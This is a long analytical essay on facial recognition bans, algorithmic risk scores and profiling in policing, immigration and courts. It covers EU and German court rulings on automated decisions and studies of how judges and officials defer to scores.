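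San Francisco partly anticipated these workarounds when it banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019. The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology, or information obtained from it, on city-issued software or devices. It defines the technology as a process that "assists in identifying" a person, so calling a match a lead does not take it outside the ban. The ban exempts results that a department receives unintentionally, if the department did not "request or solicit" them and reports them in its annual surveillance report.

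Officers nevertheless asked outside agencies to run at least five searches in 2020 and 2021, none of which produced a match. The department reported the requests to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests broke the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. The department faced no consequences from the city.

Police might have been able to get matches lawfully without asking for them. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said police commonly sent other agencies flyers with pictures of suspects, and those agencies might run the pictures through their own software unasked. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle had reported that police charged a man with a gun offence after a regional intelligence centre identified him by a face search. Police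 said they had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means, while the centre's director said his analysts always pass on leads. The exception would cover such a result if the department logged it, and it is very hard to prove from a flyer that the sender hoped for a search.

Austin's 2020 resolution addressed that gap by barring city staff from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. But Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in the nearby suburb of Leander, which had a contract with Clearview AI. Clearview's database contains billions of photos copied from social media and other websites. Austin officers explicitly asked for at least six of the searches between May 2022 and January 2024. The other seven may have been unsolicited, which could have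 made them lawful in San Francisco but not in Austin.

One detective wrote to the Leander officer that the robbery unit had referred him, so more than one person knew about the arrangement. The emails are unusually good evidence that officers went around a rule, though some may not have realised that the ban covered results from another department's search. The Austin police department said neither it nor the city had authorised the searches, and opened a review.

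A search that breaks a ban can still find the right person. One of the Austin searches identified Tyrell Johnson as a suspect in an armed robbery, which he denies committing. Prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had appeared in a video wearing the same clothes. Under Detroit's rules, the tattoo and clothes would probably count as independent evidence.

### Who can enforce San Francisco's ban

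Secure Justice, a non-profit that monitors police surveillance, sued San Francisco in 2024. It alleged that police had failed to give required notices in 42 instances and had broken the ban by outsourcing searches, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). An amendment in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) requires anyone who wants to sue to first give the city 30 days to correct the violation. A department can use that time to complete missing paperwork but not to undo a search.

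In September 2025 Matt Dorsey, a member of the board, introduced a bill to stop courts from awarding legal costs to people who win such cases. He said the costs rule encouraged baseless lawsuits, and accused Secure Justice's director, who had helped write the ordinance, of seeking to profit from it, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Under his bill the ban would remain, but few non-profits could afford to enforce it. By July 2026 the board was due to consider a larger bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to Bultman (2026), in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*.

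### A match from a private mailing list

Police sometimes don't need to ask anyone for a face search. After a woman withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at Maryland banks, a bank investigator emailed her picture to Crimedex, a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

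The investigator told police in one county that "facial recognition software" had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. According to Yu and Wessler, detectives compared the photos, thought Williams and the suspect looked alike, and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams spent six months in jail.

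A ban on police searches would not have prevented this, because the police never ran a search. Even a careful detective in the second or third county would have had trouble treating the name as only a lead, because the email described it as a recognition. Detroit's requirement for independent evidence would have helped if the officers had asked where the name came from.

### Live cameras at a British port

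ICE has given its officers a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan faces. The UK Home Office has tested live cameras, which compare every passing face with a watchlist of wanted people, at Holyhead, the main port for ferry passengers from Ireland. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) describes plans for a three-day trial in November 2025, and the Home Office's *Live facial recognition in Immigration Enforcement* announces another for the last week of February 2026.

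Under the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, published during that second week, the department uses the cameras to find people returning in breach of a deportation order or wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. According to its *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0*, it relies on implied powers from the Immigration Act 1971 rather than on a law written for the technology.

The software generates an alert when it finds a possible match. The Home Office's operating procedure, *IE LFR SOP V2.0*, has separate roles for an operator and an "engagement officer", which suggests that one person handles the alerts and another approaches the traveller. If the operator only compares two faces, the check has the same weakness as the detectives' comparison in the Williams case. The engagement officer's check is stronger because the traveller is present and the officer can ask for documents.

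That second stage has to rule out most of the people flagged, because nearly everyone who passes the cameras is not on the list. If 5,000 passengers walk past and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 (invented figures), it will produce five false alerts. If one person on the watchlist is also travelling and the software spots them, only one alert in six will be right. If officers approach each flagged traveller expecting a mistake, most will face only a short delay. The officer decides what happens next, so the UK's restriction on solely automated decisions probably does not apply, but the software alone selects whom to examine.

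In guidance dated 28 August 2026, the Home Office (2026) set out how the Passport Office and another support team must handle requests from elsewhere in the department to search passport and immigration photos. As in Austin and Leander, one body holds the photos and another requests the search, but this arrangement is official, with a request template and provision for audits. The passport database includes millions of people whom police have never arrested, so a search can turn up an innocent lookalike from a far larger group than the people in the St Louis mugshots.

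## 2022 to 2026: European courts ask how much weight a score carries

In most of the earlier cases, courts did not have to rule on whether software had made a decision. In 2022 and 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court looked more closely at what software produces before an official acts on it. The ruling with the widest effect concerned a private credit bureau, and how far it applies to visa and police tools is still uncertain.

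### Passenger data: five wrong hits in six

A 2016 directive on passenger name records (PNR) requires airlines to send the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and with preset criteria for spotting people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. When it finds a match, a member of staff reviews the data and decides whether to pass the case to the police or another authority.

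The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's version of these rules in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). On 21 June 2022 the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, according to its press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

In its full ruling, the CJEU relied on European Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers rejected the matches for at least five of every six people the software had identified. According to a letter from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, the software flagged 590 of every 100,000 passengers in 2019 and the units passed on 110, so reviewers dropped 81 per cent of the hits. This is slightly below five in six, perhaps because the two figures cover different periods or count hits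 differently.

Reviewers thought the 110 cases deserved a further look, which does not mean the people were criminals. But the reviewers clearly used their own judgement, since they disagreed with the software about four times in five, while New York's immigration supervisors almost never departed from a recommendation to detain. The default may explain part of the difference, because a passenger travels on if the reviewer does nothing with a hit, whereas a supervisor in New York had to justify releasing someone.

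The judges accepted the error rate because people were there to catch the errors, and held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on that review working properly. They therefore set conditions for it:

- Staff must review every hit individually, using clear and objective criteria, and may pass a case on only if the review supports a reasonable suspicion.
- The authority that receives the case may not take an adverse decision only because of the automated result. Where appropriate, it must prefer the reviewer's finding to the software's.
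- The units must keep records of the processing, including the reviews.
- The preset criteria must include facts in a passenger's favour as well as against, and may not discriminate, even indirectly, on grounds such as race or religion.
- Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. There, the judge must be able to examine the criteria themselves.

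The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer can't check the flag and the passenger can't contest it. It is less clear whether a unit may use machine learning once to produce criteria and then freeze them, as Canada's immigration department does with its "if-then" rules, because a frozen model doesn't change by itself but can still be too opaque to check.

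As the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges did not specify how many false positives would make a system disproportionate. A government could therefore have argued that the review was working even if reviewers had rejected 19 hits in 20.

### Hesse and Hamburg: when the analysis itself needs a justification

Two German states, Hesse and Hamburg, had passed laws that let police link separate databases and search them together to prevent serious crime. Hesse's police used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's had not yet used the power. On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the crime-prevention part of both laws.

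The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis for the prevention* (2023), a press release, explains that analysing stored data interferes with people's rights separately from collecting it, because it can generate information that nobody had before. The interference happens before any officer acts on the result, so a state cannot answer the complaint by promising that an officer will decide. In its full judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) set out what makes the analysis more or less intrusive:

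| | Less intrusive | More intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Limited types and amounts | Practically everything the police hold, including data on people with no link to a crime |
| Search | An officer enters known facts and the software finds matches | The software looks for statistical patterns without a lead from a specific case |
| Result | Dangerous places | A machine's evaluation of how dangerous a person is |
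| Method | A set number of programmed steps | Complex matching, or self-learning systems that refine profiles or create new ones |

The more intrusive the analysis, the stronger the reason the police need. For the most intrusive kind, they need an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life, limb or liberty. This requires specific facts, not just general experience, suggesting that a certain kind of harm will occur within a foreseeable time and involve particular people. For less intrusive analysis, either an identifiable danger or the importance of what is at risk may be enough. If the law limits the software to finding what officers could have found more slowly by hand, the police may only need to use the data in line with the purpose for which they hold it.

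Hesse's and Hamburg's laws contained almost no limits on data or methods, so the judges applied the strictest standard, and both laws failed it. Police in Hesse said that in practice every analysis started from an offence or a suspected one, but the judges held that this still did not meet the standard. They also rejected the argument that no software could yet do everything the laws allowed, because a law has to be judged by what it permits. Hamburg's legislators had tried to rule out the more far-reaching uses by calling the process data "interpretation" instead of "analysis", but the judges found that the word set no clear limit.

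Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until the end of September 2023, but on stricter terms. Police had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence, expect similar offences that would endanger life or the state, and explain this in writing each time. They also had to leave out data from the most intrusive surveillance, such as telephone tapping and undercover investigators.

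The ruling did not stop other states from introducing such systems. On the same day, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced he would prepare a legal basis for the state's own police analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

### SCHUFA: the score becomes the decision

In the 2014 dispute over car finance, Germany's highest civil court held that SCHUFA's credit score only prepared a lender's decision. A later case, also involving SCHUFA, overturned this view in EU law. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its business partners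 made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to a Verfassungsblog (2023) post, the case was the first in which the Court of Justice interpreted the article.

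The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), delivered on 7 December, takes the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the judges held that the concept was broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met.
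3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". That was significant enough.

Producing the score was therefore a decision in itself, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges rejected the view that only the lender made a decision, because it would let organisations circumvent the article. The bureau would not have to explain its method to the person scored. The lender might owe that person an explanation, but usually could not give one because it did not know the method.

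Under the ruling, a bank employee who opens the file and signs the refusal no longer makes the score advisory. Courts now assess the score first and consider the employee's behaviour only as evidence of the score's effect. The ruling treats one process as two decisions, the score and the refusal, so it covers some of the cases that the European Parliament's rejected word "predominantly" would have covered, without changing the word "solely".

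SCHUFA's scoring was now prohibited unless it fell under an exception in Article 22, such as authorisation by a national law with suitable safeguards. Germany had a law on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, because the law regulated the use of scores and not their production.

### When the same agency makes and uses the score

A visa service usually builds and runs its own tool, with no separate bureau, and employs the officer who sees the result. The ruling can be read as covering this arrangement or as excluding it.

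The narrower reading relies on the judges' statement that the gap in protection arises where "three stakeholders are involved": the person, the bureau and the lender. A visa applicant can ask one organisation for both the scoring method and the reasons for the decision. On this view, the SCHUFA rule need not extend to a visa service, and the only question is whether its officer's review is real.

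The broader reading is better supported, although the court has not adopted it for a case in which one agency both produces and uses the score. The judges based their wide definition of "decision" on the wording and purpose of the GDPR before they mentioned the three parties. If the rule covered only scores from outside suppliers, an agency could avoid it by moving the software in-house. The same gap in protection can arise within one agency. If an officer really reviews the case, the final decision is not solely automated, and if the score is not a decision either, Article 22 does not entitle the applicant to an explanation of it, even though the agency knows how it works.

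The judges also did not define "strongly". The phrase "almost all cases" would fit the New York detention recommendations if EU law applied there. It would be much harder to apply to Croydon, where visa officers refused only about half of Red applicants. Spain's VioGén looks more likely to fall under the ruling, because police nearly always kept its automatic rating. But police work usually comes under the Law Enforcement Directive, which has similar wording that the court was not interpreting. New rulings from Luxembourg no longer bind UK courts.

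Two years before the SCHUFA ruling, Binns and Veale (2021) had examined such processes in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on what they call multi-stage profiling, in which several automated and human steps lead to one outcome. They identified five difficulties in applying Article 22, which also affect the tools described here:

- An agency may review most cases properly but leave a subset of people to the machine. An average override rate can hide this.
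- It may be unclear which step is the decision. SCHUFA settles this for some scores.
- An effect may count as significant because it could happen, or only because it did happen to this person. A traveller whom the software flags and an officer then clears falls between the two.
- An early automated step can rule out an outcome before a human gets involved, as Durham's high-risk rating appears to have done with its rehabilitation programme.
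- Attention to the final step can distract from the importance of the earlier ones.

Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend each other's work, published a review of the article that calls it "brief and astute". The article's approach suggests asking about each step of a visa decision separately. If the relevant step is the refusal, defenders of a triage tool can point to the flagged applicants who still got a visa. If it is the sorting, officers follow the tool in nearly every case, and the question is whether extra scrutiny and delay are significant effects.

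### The Dutch visa profile

The Dutch foreign ministry's system for short-stay visas shows how much this choice matters. The ministry began developing the system, called Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (IOB), or information-supported decision-making, in 2015. The public did not know about it until the newspaper NRC and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports revealed it in April 2023.

The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, explained the system in written answers to parliament that June, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Podt* (2023). IOB checks what the ministry and its partner agencies already know about the applicant, the employer and the sponsor, for example whether someone claimed asylum after an earlier visa. It also compares the application with group profiles. Each profile combines at least three of seven characteristics: nationality, age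 group, sex, marital status, occupation, purpose of the trip and place of application. A profile must include details of both the person and the trip, so nationality and sex can be combined with purpose of the trip, but not with age group alone.

Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling* gives two examples of risk profiles: Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who apply in Paramaribo, and unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 who want a tourist visa. Applicants whom the system scores as high risk automatically go into an "intensive track", which can mean months of delay. According to Hoekstra, most profiles instead mark applicants as promising.

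Hoekstra told MPs that the algorithm was not self-learning, since officials had written its "if-then" rules. But those fixed rules generate about 1,100 profiles a month from current data, so the criteria applied to applicants change. If officials review every new profile, which would mean checking about 50 each working day, the system resembles the preset criteria that the EU's judges accepted in a ruling that covers only passenger data. If they don't, it comes close to what the judges prohibited.

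The ministry's own data protection officer had given a negative verdict on IOB in a memo of 12 March 2021, according to the second opinion that the ministry then commissioned from the consultancy Privacy Management Partners. Lighthouse Reports quotes the officer's advice to "immediately stop profiling visa applicants" partly by nationality and treating them unequally as a result. One of the officer's legal objections was that nationality indirectly reveals sensitive data that the GDPR protects more strictly, according to *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP* (2023), advice to the ministry from the Landsadvocaat, the state's lawyers.

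The ministry replied that an earlier data protection officer had approved the system. Its outside advisers had concluded that the use of nationality had a legal basis, was necessary and was not discrimination. This is partly fair, because visa law itself distinguishes between nationalities. But the advisers considered the process fair only if the algorithm was not biased, which they could not determine without a statistical study, according to the passage an MP quotes in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024).

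In the ministry's main defence, Hoekstra wrote that IOB advises how intensively to examine a file and has no influence on refusal rates, because an officer may refuse only an applicant who fails to meet the EU's visa conditions. The government said in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023) that it had classified IOB as a risk model only as a precaution, since an algorithm did steer how staff handled applications.

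The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained make "no influence" hard to accept without more evidence. As of March 2023, officers had refused 33 per cent of applications in the intensive track and 3.5 per cent in the normal one. If the general refusal rate of 13 per cent that MPs had cited still applied, and there were only two tracks, about a third of applications were in the intensive track and they produced about four-fifths of all refusals. As with Croydon's Red applicants, the figures don't separate the effect of weaker cases from that of closer scrutiny.

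Under the SCHUFA test, a high-risk score clearly did not lead to refusal "in almost all cases", since two-thirds of the applicants in the intensive track were not refused. The ministry's position is much weaker if the sorting itself counts as the decision, because software chose the track automatically and a delay of months can make someone miss a wedding or a funeral. The ministry could still argue that a delay is too slight to count, or that visa law authorises the sorting, but neither argument depends on an officer making the final decision.

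DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023) reported in May that the Dutch data protection authority had summoned Hoekstra to explain the system. In June Hoekstra told parliament that the authority had asked for information but had not examined the software. The ministry did not abandon the system after the SCHUFA ruling that December. In March 2025 *Information Supported Decision*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, still listed it as "in use".

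In that entry the ministry maintains that the software is "never a ground for refusing a visa" and that its impact is therefore minimal. The ministry also says it compares officers' decisions with the software's advice to see whether they follow it blindly, which is a useful safeguard. It has not published its data protection assessment. In one place it says it has carried out a human rights assessment, and in another that the assessment is still to come.

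### ETIAS and profiling by statute

Hoekstra also pointed out that the EU had written similar profiling into law. The revised rules for its shared visa database provide for an algorithm that compares applications with risk indicators, which combine details such as age group, sex, nationality and place of residence.

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) extends this approach to visitors who do not need a visa. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, these visitors must apply online for permission to travel, and software checks each application against police and migration databases and against "screening rules". These rules are a profiling algorithm whose indicators can also include education and occupation. The regulation bars indicators based solely on a person's age or sex, and all indicators based on race, religion or similar characteristics.

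If the software finds no match, it issues the authorisation without human involvement. If it finds one, officials take over, and the regulation forbids national units from deciding automatically on the basis of a risk indicator. The software may therefore approve applications but not refuse them, as in Canada's visitor visa triage, and flagged travellers wait for a human review.

The EU openly authorised this profiling and attached conditions. But a ban on automatic refusal protects flagged travellers only if officials are willing to disagree with the software. The passenger data units rejected about four in five hits, and the share that officials reject under ETIAS would be among the most useful figures its operators could publish.

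## 2016 to 2026: what studies measure when officials see a score

A rejection rate like the one ETIAS could publish shows how often officials disagree with software, but not how often the software changes their minds. An official who agrees with a recommendation may have deferred to it or reached the same view independently, and the record is the same in either case.

### Agreement and influence

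Suppose officials at a visa office follow a tool's recommendation in 95 of every 100 cases, the same rate as police using Spain's VioGén. Without the tool, they would have reached the recommended result in 90 of the 100. The tool raised agreement by only 5 cases, so it would be wrong to say it decided all 95.

Those 5 are a net figure. The tool may have led officials to agree with it in 5 of the 10 cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Or it may have led them to agree in all 10 and to disagree in 5 others, perhaps because they distrusted it. Agreement ends at 95 either way, but the tool changed 5 decisions in the first scenario and 15 in the second.

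Another office might also follow its tool in 95 cases, although its officials would have reached the recommended result in only 50 without it. The tool changed at least 45 decisions there. Both offices have the same acceptance rate, so finding the difference requires comparing similar cases decided with and without the tool. The most reliable way to do that is to choose at random which files show the recommendation.

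Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between agreeing with a score and deferring to it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. Comparing that rate between groups can show that one group relied on the AI more, but the rate includes every case in which participants simply thought the AI was right.

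### Bail decisions with and without a score

Researchers have made this comparison using real decisions in US courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go free on a promise to return or must first deposit money (cash bail). Dozens of places give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

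*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. The researchers therefore knew what the tool recommended in every case, including those where the judge did not. The table's counts, which cover 1,891 first arrests, come from a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

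| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail where the tool recommended release | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation three times in four, but they would have matched it seven times in ten even without the score. The score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, though with a sample this size the true figure could be between about 2 and 9.5 points.

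Imai and colleagues (third row) reported that the score had little overall effect on decisions, and the share of people given cash bail hardly changed. But that share fell among people the tool rated safe and rose among those it rated risky, and the two changes cancelled out. An agency that compared only its total refusal rate before and after introducing a tool could miss an effect like this.

In the final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues found a larger shift for people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime. Judges released 58 per cent of them without payment when they could not see the score, and 45 per cent when they could. Arrests, missed court dates and days in jail did not change. Griffin and colleagues think this is probably because the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County and bail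 deterred very few people.

The second trial, in Utah, is closer to visa work because the judges never met the defendant. They decided from a file containing the charges, the arresting officer's statement and any criminal records they looked up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from the trial in four counties. When the tool recommended release, judges imposed cash bail about 80 per cent of the time if they could not see it and about 72 per cent of the time if they could.

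Overall, decisions in Utah matched the recommendation in about 42 per cent of cases without the score and 48 per cent with it. The score had about the same effect in Dane County, around six percentage points, although the judge there agreed with the tool in most cases and Utah's judges agreed in fewer than half. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show how much the score influenced decisions.

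### The Home Office's test of asylum summaries

In 2024 the Home Office tried to measure how two AI tools affected its asylum staff. One summarised interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other searched for and summarised country policy information. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with interview summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. The review therefore took about 49 minutes instead of 72.

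The Home Office concluded that the summaries did not affect the quality of decisions, because quality checks gave similar results for the test and comparison groups. But the comparison group had only 15 caseworkers, who logged 95 cases, compared with 334 in the test group. If caseworkers normally granted half of claims, a difference of up to 11 percentage points between groups of that size could easily arise by chance. An effect as large as the bail score's would not have shown up. The Home Office said the numbers were too small to test fully for differences between groups of applicants.

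In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants, but the pilot therefore could not show whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary. If the Home Office used the tool without those specialists and the error rate stayed the same, caseworkers would receive about 90 bad summaries in every 1,000 claims.

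The department interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied on the tool too much. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. They may be right, but a caseworker who never learned of a detail missing from the summary couldn't report that its absence had mattered.

The Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for the immediate suspension of both tools because they shape what caseworkers see, which a human signature does not address. It cites the finding that 23 per cent of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries, but that was only six people in a survey with 26 usable responses. The group's main argument is stronger. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal opinion makes a similar point, that both tools create new text for the official to consider instead of just indexing existing material. A minister told Parliament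 in 2026 that the Home Office had not yet rolled out the interview tool operationally, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

### Tests with border guards and police

A border guard can usefully check software only if the guard is good at the task. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes a test in which border guards looked for morphed passport photos, which blend two faces so that two people can use one passport. Even with a trusted live photo beside the suspect one, the guards were right 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

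Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent of a guard's. When the two disagree, the detector will be right about five times in six, so always giving the guard the last word would make the checks less accurate. According to the Reading article, combining the two can outperform either alone, but this depends on when the guard should prevail.

In 2026, the UK's College of Policing was recruiting police and intelligence staff for a ten-minute survey experiment on AI-assisted risk assessment. It wanted at least 120 responses, about 24 for each version. If each person made a single yes-or-no choice, the difference between two versions would have to be nearly 30 percentage points to stand out from chance, so a finding of "no effect" would mean little.

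Police trials of AI that drafts reports have measured whether it saves time. The ACLU of North Dakota cites one trial that found no time saved and another in which each incident took 18.5 minutes longer. Neither result shows whether the draft changed what the officer later said about the incident.

### Judges who depart from the score

Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for sentencing in 2002. Judges could use it to send low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies to probation or treatment instead of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge diverted only about 40 per cent of the people the score recommended for diversion. In Kentucky, the median judge overruled the default attached to a bail score about two-thirds of the time.

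A high override rate is as hard to interpret as a low one, because judges who often depart from the recommendation may still be influenced by the score. Stevenson and Doleac found in a 2019 working paper that after Virginia introduced risk scores, people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, although judges seemed to use the scores less over time. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, some judges also had no diversion programme to send people to, so some of their departures had nothing to do with their opinion of the score.

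Young defendants lost the most. The Washington Informer reports that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and that their sentences grew by 12 per cent relative to older people's. The researchers calculated that the gaps by race and age would have widened if judges had always followed the score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded in the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, that judges departed from the score systematically, and suggested that the judges had aims other than reducing risk. The score produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

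A recommendation can also influence someone who learns nothing from it. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright thinks the recommendation may have reduced the judge's share of the blame if the released person committed a crime.

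That could help to explain New York's immigration detention figures. Until ICE removed the software's release recommendation in 2017, a supervisor who followed it could cite it if something went wrong. But most releases had never followed such a recommendation, so this can only be part of the explanation. Findings from the courts may also not apply to ICE, because its officers lack judges' prestige and independence, as Hausman (2025) points out in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*.

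Records also can't show why an official mentioned a score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures. A judge might cite a score that supports a decision already made and leave out one that doesn't.

### What experiments find about deference

Experiments with invented cases can vary the advice while keeping everything else the same. Green and Chen (2020) had 2,140 members of the public simulate two kinds of high-stakes government decision, and found that seeing a risk score made them care more about risk and less about other goals. If visa officers respond the same way, a warning about forged documents could outweigh a strong reason for the visit, even if the officer never consciously deferred to it.

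*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands in which participants judged teachers whose predicted performance conflicted with other evidence. In the first study, 605 people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the paper calls selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

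The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere or for Dutch officials ten years later. Selective adherence would be hard to see in an agency's records, because the average acceptance rate could stay the same while officers accepted adverse advice more often for one nationality and less often for another.

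Averages can also hide differences in how officials respond to different scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and had a more accurate view of what AI could do. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and participants in such an experiment don't face the pressure of a real decision.

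### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the risk-score experiment, reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 require that officials keep their discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" involvement. He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. Officials can satisfy the first with a nominal reviewer. The other two assume that people can tell good advice from bad, and most studies suggest that they do so poorly. Explanations can even make people trust wrong advice more. London police using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

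His second argument is that oversight rules legitimise bad tools. An agency can praise the software as better than people, then answer critics by saying that a person decides. Blame also moves down to the staff. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man whom facial recognition had misidentified, their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had also said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

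Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that one that improves sentencing must change some of them. This argument is stronger against tools meant to improve decisions than against visa routing, which could save staff time without changing any outcome. The Home Office can therefore claim without contradiction that its routing is useful and doesn't influence decisions, though the claim may not be true.

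The usual reply to Green is that officials ignore scores more often than they follow them. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* says that judges frequently disregard the assessments, which has limited the tools' effect on bail and detention. Shang's *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (2025) says that New York City's judges don't follow their assessment's recommendations either. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, calls the effect of such tools on bail and sentencing "modest or nonexistent".

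Green accepts that judges often override scores but argues that they usually do so badly, by detaining people whom the tool would release and treating Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. The Utah figures partly support him, because judges there imposed cash bail on most people the tool would have released.

Even so, Green's claim is too broad. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, mainly because they would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. In Virginia, the gaps by race and age would have been wider if judges had always followed the score. Green himself cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), which found that staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors.

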